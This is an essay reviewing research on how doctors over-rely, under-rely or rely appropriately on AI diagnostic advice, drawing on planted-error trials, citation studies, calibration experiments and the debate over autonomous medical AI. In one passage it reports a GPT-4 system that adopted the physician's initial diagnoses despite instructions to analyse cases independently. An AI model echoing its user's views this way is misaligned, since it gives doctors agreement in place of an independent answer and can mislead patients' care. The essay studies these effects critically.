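The simplest explanation is that accepting advice takes less effort than checking it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultations, argues that people choose the option that takes the least mental effort, which often means accepting the system's output at face value. Checking takes time in every case but helps only in the few where the advice is wrong. This would explain why many of the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment followed faulty alerts despite having a drug reference to hand. PSQH describes a similar idea, that people mentally hand the task and responsibility for it to the machine and become less vigilant than they would be alone.

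The belief that the machine knows better probably also matters in some cases, but over-reliance does not seem to require it. The doctors in the chest X-ray study were misled about as much by advice they attributed to a human as by advice they attributed to an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reported on a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, who adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought a human specialist or an AI had written them. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to go along with advice.

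Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves, while software can show its answer before they start. That answer may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, and doctors may look mainly for features that fit it. Anchoring can't fully explain over-reliance, because in two of the experiments below, doctors also abandoned correct answers they had given before seeing any advice.

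Time pressure should make over-reliance worse. Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time constraints among the factors that affect automation bias, because they use up the attention that checking requires. Experience has less consistent effects. According to PSQH, people rely less on technology as they become more confident in their own decisions, but familiarity with a system can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information.

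An LLM's assured, well-written paragraph may persuade people when a bare flag would not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no studies that tested it directly. The closest evidence is indirect. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise confidence, but most of their participants had no expertise in the subject. In a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong advice in hesitant and in assured wording.

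### Experiments with planted errors

Most experiments on over-reliance plant errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

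Doctors also differ widely in how often wrong advice misleads them. In the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, 28% of radiologists got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% got it right every time. Among the other doctors, 42% were always misled and 17% never were. Each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the same people would be misled again. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted which doctors were misled.

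These two experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap comes from missing the help of right advice rather than from harm done by wrong advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a small pilot study, avoids this problem by recording answers before and after the advice. General practitioners assessed skin lesions, then saw made-up AI findings and could change their answers. When the AI was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points, so they would have been unlikely to seek a second opinion.

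One proposed remedy is to show doctors what the AI based its answer on. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomised study using written cases. According to Bokov and colleagues' summary, advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. An explanation can reveal a mistake only to someone who studies it and knows what the AI should have based its answer on.

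Training is another obvious remedy, and Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and appeared in NEJM AI in 2026. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half saw the unaltered recommendations.

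Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported and opposed each one, for their final choice and for suitable next steps. The score therefore reflects the quality of their reasoning as well as their answer.

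| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures, from the preprint, are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the adjusted loss in reasoning score on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Participants had just spent 20 hours learning to question ChatGPT's advice, and they could choose whether to consult it. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

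The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much training helped the physicians. It also had no group without AI. If these physicians would have scored 75% unaided, most of the 14-point difference would come from help that the group given flawed advice did not get, and the errors would have done little harm. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but the trial's design does not support this. Still, the general practitioners' before-and-after results and the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, which did include cases without alerts, make it likely that the flawed advice caused a good part of the loss.

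Half of the cases in the flawed group contained an error, far more than a doctor would tolerate from a real tool. If wrong advice lowers the score on a case by 28 points, a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases lowers the average score by only 1.4 points, and its correct advice could easily make up for that. But a doctor who has seen a tool be right for months may check it less than one who sees three errors in an afternoon, so each error could lower scores more than it did in the trial.

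ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, but its age matters less because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Newer models change how often doctors get wrong advice, but don't obviously make doctors better at recognising it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of warnings, used ChatGPT-5.1 and is covered in the section on appropriate reliance.

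Doctors could be more careful in practice than on written cases, because they can question the patient again or ask a colleague, and their mistakes have consequences. Interruptions and fatigue could also make them less careful. Evidence from real treatment is scarce, but *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, the recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

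### When a citation appears to support the answer

Many clinical LLMs now cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors use these citations. They built a system called CORA, in which an LLM answers questions using passages retrieved from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. The study is especially useful because CORA produced all the wrong answers itself, without the researchers planting any.

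The 46 participants, all physicians working in dermatology, came from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first gave their own answer, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and decided whether to change their own.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of these physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance 64.6%, so they were not simply copying CORA. The results differ when the decisions are split by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

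| | Switched to CORA's right answer after being wrong | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians gave up their own answer more often when a citation appeared to support CORA's, whether CORA was right or wrong. They were also worse at telling right advice from wrong. Without such a citation, they gave up their answer in 34% of cases where CORA was right and they were wrong, and in 8% of cases where CORA was wrong and they were right. With one, the figures were 77% and 65%.

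The fall from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for the lower figure is 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not control which answers had convincing citations. Physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have called a passage supportive because they already believed the answer. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment would have to vary the citations and the correctness of the answers separately to show that apparent support causes over-reliance.

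It is also unclear whether these physicians were biased, because a supportive citation was real evidence that CORA was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. In the individual disagreements in the table, where a citation seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). Switching to CORA's answer was therefore more likely to help than hurt, as it was for the doctor with the 95% tool.

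These physicians did check the citations. The study required them to judge every cited passage, and the relevant sentences were highlighted, but they mistook passages about the right disease or drug for proof of the answer. Automation bias means relying on a system instead of looking, so it does not describe this error well. It better describes a busy doctor who sees a row of citations and opens none of them, which the study did not test.

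The physicians were more accurate with CORA than without it, which is a strong reply to worries about over-reliance. On the study's counts, CORA itself was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by copying every answer than they did by using their judgement. Newer models would probably widen that gap. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could host itself, while GPT-5 with the same search system scored 93% on the larger set from which the questions came.

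But CORA may not have caused all of the improvement. Every physician answered first alone and then with CORA's help, and no comparison group got a second try or a textbook instead. The average also hides harm to individual patients. In 17 decisions, a physician gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. In practice, each of those patients would have been better off if the doctor had never consulted CORA, and the gains for other patients would not undo that harm. Exam questions also count every mistake equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than prescribing an unnecessary cream.

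Even so, the physicians' most common mistake was failing to take correct advice. Of their 128 final wrong answers, 61, or nearly half, came after CORA had offered the right answer. In 17 cases (13%), the physician abandoned a right answer when CORA was wrong.

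## Under-reliance: rejecting advice that is right

Those 61 answers are examples of under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. This can happen when the system reports so little confidence in a correct finding that the doctor does not act on it. A doctor can also discount a correct finding even when the system reports an appropriate level of confidence. The doctor might distrust software in general, for instance, or remember a mistake the program made last month.

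### What an understated risk costs

Suppose an AI system estimates the risk that a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung, and a doctor uses the estimate to decide whether to order a scan. Suppose also that missing a clot is 20 times as bad as scanning a patient who doesn't have one. If a needless scan costs 1 unit and the true risk is p, the average costs are:

Cost of not scanning = 20 × p

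Cost of scanning = 1 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the doctor should scan any patient whose risk is higher than that. This calculation assumes that the scan never misses a clot, and it leaves out the downside of scans that find one.

| True risk | Reported risk | What the doctor does | Average cost | Cost of the better choice | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
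| 10% | 3% | Does not scan | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3% | 10% | Scans | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.37 |

The first estimate is underconfident that the patient has a clot or, equally, overconfident that the patient has none. Both estimates are off by seven percentage points, but understating the risk causes about three times as much loss as overstating it. This is because the extra loss from a wrong decision is 21 times the distance between the true risk and the threshold, and a risk of 10% is 5.2 points above the threshold, while a risk of 3% is only 1.8 points below it. A risk can be at most 4.8 points below the threshold, so the extra loss from a needless scan is never more than 1 unit, whereas the extra loss from a missed clot can reach 20.

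Developers should not respond by inflating every estimate. A program that overstated three low risks for every high risk it understated would do about as much harm through needless scans as through missed clots. Overstating a risk is also the worse error when it leads to a dangerous procedure, such as major surgery for a condition that would have done little harm.

An error doesn't change the decision if the true and reported risks are on the same side of the threshold. If the true risk is 40% and the program reports 10%, the doctor still orders the scan. Yet that 30-point gap would add far more to the expected calibration error than the 7-point gap that leads to a missed clot.

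By the same calculation, a doctor who treats a correct estimate of 10% as if it were 3% also loses 1.1 units. Doctors can easily make this mistake with a program that gives many false alarms. Most of the head CT program's flags were wrong, and a radiologist who notices this may start to ignore them. But a flag still means a 27% chance of a bleed, which is far above the threshold for a second look if a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as a needless look.

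### How confident errors lead to later distrust

People may also discount good advice because they received bad advice earlier. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

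For the control group, the AI was consistently more confident when its answers were right. A second group saw the same pattern, except that answers 11 to 15 were all wrong despite confidence scores of 70% to 100%. Afterwards, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%.

A follow-up experiment varied the number of confident errors and tracked how participants recovered. Over the last 20 questions, those who had seen five errors judged the answers almost as well as those who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). They had relearned how to read the AI's confidence but remained reluctant to act on it. Distrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the confident errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets fell by almost a cent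 on that subject and about half a cent on the other.

Underconfidence did less damage to trust. A third group saw five right answers with confidence scores of only 10% to 40%, and their bets fell much less than those of the group that saw confident errors. But they then earned almost as little, at 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 in that group and 5.2 in the control group.

Some of this caution was reasonable at first, because the AI had just been wrong five times in a row, but it became under-reliance as good answers accumulated. The bets are an indirect measure of trust, since participants could also bet that the AI was wrong. The game took about seven minutes and gave instant feedback, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn that a recommendation was wrong, or never find out. Distrust might fade during the wait, though a missed cancer is harder to forget than a lost bet. If the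 result carries over to hospitals, an overconfident program could cause harm twice, first when doctors accept its errors and later when they ignore its advice after it has improved.

### Does showing the AI's work help?

A developer might try to win back trust by showing doctors how the AI reached its answer. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied this with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. One version was agentic, meaning it could search the literature, analyse images and run clinical calculators as it worked, and it displayed these steps. The other was the same model without tools. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the standard drug. The agentic version looked up a guideline, found that adenosine was unsafe with asthma, and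 changed its recommendation to verapamil.

Three physicians reviewed 315 cases between them. Each case had three answers, one from each version of o3 and one from the older GPT-4o, and the physicians ranked these by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted only if it ranked first.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians ranked first ("over-reliance") | 49 of about 205 (23.9%) | 67 of about 245 (27.4%) |
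| Right answers that physicians did not rank first ("aversion") | 5 of about 110 (4.6%) | 37 of about 70 (52.9%) |

The over-reliance figures are percentages of the wrong answers, not of the answers that physicians trusted. Among the answers physicians ranked first, 32% of those from the agentic version, which had tools, were wrong, compared with 66% of those from the version without tools. Both versions did badly on these cases, which all required an image, and the agentic version was right only 35% of the time.

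The ranking system produces much of the 52.9%, so the figure does not show that physicians reject most right answers from an ordinary model. Only one answer per case could come first, so if both versions of o3 were right, at least one had to count as distrusted. That was usually the ordinary version, because physicians almost always put the agentic version first when it was right. If all three answers were wrong, one still had to come first and count as over-reliance. The physicians never gave their own diagnosis or treated anyone, so the study cannot show how often they would have turned down right advice.

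The study is better evidence of what physicians prefer. They preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases, most often (in 119 cases) because it cited literature or guidelines. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, apparent support from citations was associated with over-reliance. In the present study, the gap in over-reliance between the two versions is small enough to be due to chance, so there is little sign that visible evidence made physicians better at spotting wrong answers.

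### The argument for AI without a doctor

If doctors often reject correct advice, some patients might be better off when no doctor can overrule the AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026, makes this argument. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs the health company Curai Health.

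They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and as doctors who rely on it lose skills. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they say, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

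Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that combining humans and AI improved results when the humans were better alone and worsened them when the AI was better alone. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

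Even doctors who are not stubborn can do harm by overriding a tool. In the earlier example of a tool that is right 95% of the time, the tool is right in 190 of its disagreements with the doctor and the doctor is right in 40. A doctor who always follows the tool makes 50 errors. One who keeps their own view in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, avoids 20 of those errors but adds 95, for a total of 125. To make no more errors than by always following the tool, the doctor would have to be almost five times as likely to keep their view when right as when wrong.

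The dermatology study shows how hard this is. The physicians were nearly twice as likely to resist CORA's bad advice as its good advice (65% against 36%). But CORA was right much more often than wrong in these disagreements, so they needed to be about 3.6 times as likely to break even. By resisting, they kept 31 right answers but missed 61 others.

Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake. According to Medical Economics, Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and Curai Health. In an earlier essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla disclosed an investment in a primary-care company co-founded by his son, in which doctors supervise AI assistants. These interests are a good reason to check how the essay selects and presents studies, but they don't make the override argument wrong, and the dermatology figures support it independently. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors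 hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing the essay. Prasad, a physician who describes doctors' online response as fierce, considers its central claim entirely possible.

Some of the essay's comparisons favour AI. One system, working within a fixed budget, diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. In another comparison, o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Evidence from real patients is more limited, but in a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and more than 56 days with standard care. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a measurable target, so success at it is weak evidence about diagnosis.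 According to the essay, most of its evidence comes from simulations, and a few recent studies found doctors equal to or better than AI, for example on cases with unusual features.

### Trials of doctors, AI and both

Two trials used the same set of written cases and the same scoring scheme to compare doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians up to six cases each (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional references. About a year later, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 physicians with a version of GPT-4 they had set up for collaboration (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed their points of agreement and disagreement and critiqued each diagnosis.

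| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (mean score) | 75% | 82% (AI second), 85% (AI first) | 87% |

The first trial became well known because doctors who had a powerful AI tool scored about the same as those who didn't, and well below the tool itself. The doctors may never have received the advice the AI could have given. Everett and colleagues note that one proposed explanation was the doctors' lack of skill in prompting. If the doctors asked vague questions and got vague answers, they weren't rejecting good advice, so the result may not show under-reliance.

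Their own trial supports that explanation. Physicians pasted in the whole case, the AI followed a fixed procedure, and most of the gap disappeared. These doctors also had more experience with AI than those in the first trial, which may have helped. So the 16-point gap in the first trial was not an unavoidable result of involving a doctor. But doctors with AI still did not beat AI alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but AI alone was scored on only 30 answers, so doctors with AI could still be modestly worse.

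Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. In the group that answered first, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the total) after they saw the AI's view. One possible reason for the gap between the groups is that the physicians' answers influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them before answering, despite instructions to analyse the case independently, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A doctor who shares an opinion before asking for the AI's may get agreement instead of the right answer. If the doctor's opinion was wrong, the resulting error is not a case of rejecting good advice, because the AI gave none.

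Bokov and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients but slowed the physicians down. Physicians using GPT-4 again did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Meta-analyses from 2026 find that LLMs help clinicians on average with several kinds of diagnostic task, although results vary widely and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. All three trials used GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models, so AI alone would probably score higher now, and doctors would have to accept more of its advice to match it.

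Written cases also give the AI a tidy summary prepared by somebody else. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book argues for doctors aided by AI, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given such a summary and that doctors "may sometimes get in the way". He doubts that AI would do as well with patients who don't know which details matter, and cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received the written version.

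Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could become merely a bad headache. They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment. The physicians who then saw the patients could read the AI's recommendations, but made worse ones themselves. This is the best evidence in the exchange, because the patients were real and the AI gathered the information itself. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the result does not show how often they considered right advice and rejected it.

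Better recommendations may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial tested clinicians using AI, so it cannot show whether AI alone would have done better.

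### The case for a supportive role

Medical associations hold that doctors should stay in charge. The American College of Physicians says that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making", and the AMA distinguishes between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responds to the JAMA essay by saying that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. This hardly answers the essay, which is about cognitive tasks and accepts that surgery and childbirth will still need people. Associations of doctors also have an interest in keeping doctors central.

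Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* includes a more concrete defence of overriding by Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit. More than once, she writes, scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but she acted on a feeling that something was wrong, and the outcome was better for it. Clinicians at the bedside can notice things that nobody has entered into the record. But Ackerson leaves out the times when a similar feeling was mistaken, and the argument for overriding depends on how often such feelings are right compared with how often they are wrong.

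A stronger version of the case starts from the premise that AI may be the better diagnostician. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an article by the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who both worked on the trial by Goh and colleagues. They argue that a treatment decision also involves weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the result, which AI cannot do however accurate it becomes. On this view, a doctor who declines a recommended operation because the patient does not want it is not under-relying on AI. The trials cannot capture such decisions because their scoring schemes leave out patient preferences. But the argument gives doctors no reason to overrule an AI's diagnosis.

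Patients seem to want both accuracy and a doctor. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a study in which US adults chose between mock medical visits. Describing the AI as at least as good as a specialist raised their chance of choosing a visit by up to 32.5%, and having a clinician present raised it by 18.4%. Removing the doctor would also leave it unclear who pays when the AI is wrong, since current liability rules assume a clinician is supervising.

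Doctors and AI can still do better together than doctors do now. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) considers medical image reading AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and says randomised trials have confirmed it. The largest recent example is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms.

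Screening with AI would find the cancer in 67 more of every 1,000 women who have breast cancer. A screening programme that declines to use such a system therefore under-relies on AI, just as a radiologist who ignores its marks does, although no individual patient's record will show it. The benefit to women's health is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved or worsened the AI's results.

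## Appropriate reliance: whether people can learn when to trust

A hospital could end over-reliance by telling its doctors to ignore AI advice, or under-reliance by telling them always to follow it. Avoiding both errors is harder, because doctors have to treat right advice differently from wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

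### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Knowing a tool's overall accuracy is not enough to decide when to trust it. Suppose a tool is right in 70% of cases and a doctor working alone is right in 65%. The tool labels half of its answers "high confidence" and the other half "low confidence", and is right in 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. The doctor is right in 65% of cases in both groups.

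| How the doctor uses the tool | Right decisions in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 650 |
| Follows it in 70% of cases, chosen at random | 685 |
| Always follows it | 700 |
| Follows only its high-confidence answers | 775 |

The doctor in the second row matches their trust to the tool's accuracy exactly, but does worse than one who always follows it. A doctor can learn from the tool's average accuracy only whether it is the better source overall. To do better than both the tool and the doctor alone, the doctor needs a signal that separates right advice from wrong. The labels provide that signal here only because the tool's accuracy differs between them. If the tool were right 70% of the time under either label, a doctor who followed only its high-confidence answers would make 675 right decisions, fewer than if they ignored the labels and always followed the tool.

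Doctors can also judge for themselves when to trust the tool. They may know that it does badly on blurred scans, or be unusually sure of their own reading.

### What people do with a miscalibrated AI

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low, using two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether each photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. After 10 practice photos and a survey, they judged 30 more photos without learning whether they were right.

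The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, and people working alone averaged 65.1%. Only the AI's confidence differed between the groups, averaging 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

In the first experiment, only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and the three groups trusted their AIs about equally.

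They had little chance of noticing, since nobody told them which answers were right. Even with that information, 10 photos would have been too few. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of 10 right about a third of the time, so seven right answers do not show that a stated 80% is too high. By the usual statistical standards, a good chance of detecting a 10-point gap requires about 140 cases with known outcomes. Doctors often get no feedback, so they may never collect that many.

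In Li and colleagues' second experiment, new participants read a notice before the practice photos that said whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and explained the term. They also learned the right answer after each practice photo and the AI's accuracy at the end of the practice. This time, 31 of 42 people recognised the overconfident AI and 32 of 42 recognised the underconfident one.

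In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from the experiment without this help and the second from the experiment with it.

| AI's average confidence | Over-reliance: switched to a wrong AI answer | Under-reliance: did not switch to a right AI answer | Gain in accuracy from the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29.6%, 32.1% | 83.3%, 80.3% | 6.5, 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28.2%, 29.1% | 73.0%, 72.7% | 11.9, 12.5 |
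| 80% (overconfident) | 41.3%, 31.6% | 73.2%, 80.4% | 7.2, 8.0 |

The under-reliance figures look alarming because they seem to include photos that participants had already got right and so had no reason to change their answers on. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

Without help, participants accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI and missed more right answers from the underconfident one. Both kinds of miscalibration lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points. With the calibrated AI, a typical participant's accuracy would have risen from about 65% to 77%, well above the AI's 70%. So people can improve on an AI's advice when its confidence is well calibrated, at least on a task where they are nearly as good as the AI.

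### Why disclosure can backfire

The notice and feedback reduced over-reliance on the overconfident AI from 41.3% to 31.6%. But participants also rejected more of its right answers, and their gain in accuracy hardly changed. Those with the underconfident AI had learned that it was more accurate than its confidence ratings suggested, which should have led them to accept more of its advice, but their behaviour barely changed.

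The likely reason is that people came to trust the AI's answers less, as well as its confidence scores. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4 with the notice and feedback and 5.2 without them. For the underconfident AI, it was 4.4 with them and 5.0 without. The notice and feedback did not change either AI's accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, so overconfidence comes across as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill, but they did not test this explanation.

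"Backfire" is a little strong for this result, because disclosure did not make decisions less accurate on average. It replaced one kind of error with another, which could be better if the AI recommends dangerous operations but worse in the earlier example of blood clots in the lung.

The notice also gave the direction of the error but not its size. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who took 20 points off the average confidence score of 80% would have estimated the AI's accuracy at 60%, below their own, although the feedback after practice should have corrected this. A more useful notice would be "when this AI reports 80% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time". It would be better still for the developer to correct the number before anyone sees it. Li and colleagues also regard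 calibrating the AI as the real solution, but they still favour telling users when an AI is miscalibrated.

### Confidence that matches each answer

Li and colleagues called an AI calibrated if its average confidence equalled its average accuracy. That measure gives little information about whether the AI was more confident when it was right, which a person needs to know to decide case by case. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer.

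The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which made it a useful adviser, since people in a pilot study had solved only about 26%. On eight puzzles, the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and on the other five it expressed medium confidence. Participants did not know that some of the confidence labels were misleading.

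Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched more often than not when the AI was right and expressed high confidence, but kept their answer far more often than they switched when it was right and expressed low confidence. High confidence also made wrong advice more persuasive, though participants who started with the right answer still kept it more often than not.

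These results compare labels that are always truthful with labels that are always misleading. No real system is at either extreme, so better confidence scores would probably bring a gain of less than 18 points. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same AI answers, so the truthful and misleading labels were on different puzzles. One set may have had harder puzzles or a different share of right advice. Fregosi and colleagues partly acknowledge this flaw.

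Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when a label was misleading, because they rated advice with matching labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But ratings differed more between advice labelled high confidence (2.48) and low confidence (1.87), and the simplest explanation is that participants believed the labels.

### From photos and puzzles to patients

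Simple tasks let researchers control what the AI gets wrong and how confident it seems, which they can't do on a hospital ward. But the participants had little at stake, and most had no special knowledge. Li and colleagues add that people may decide more cautiously in high-risk settings such as health care. The sizes of these effects are therefore weak evidence about clinicians.

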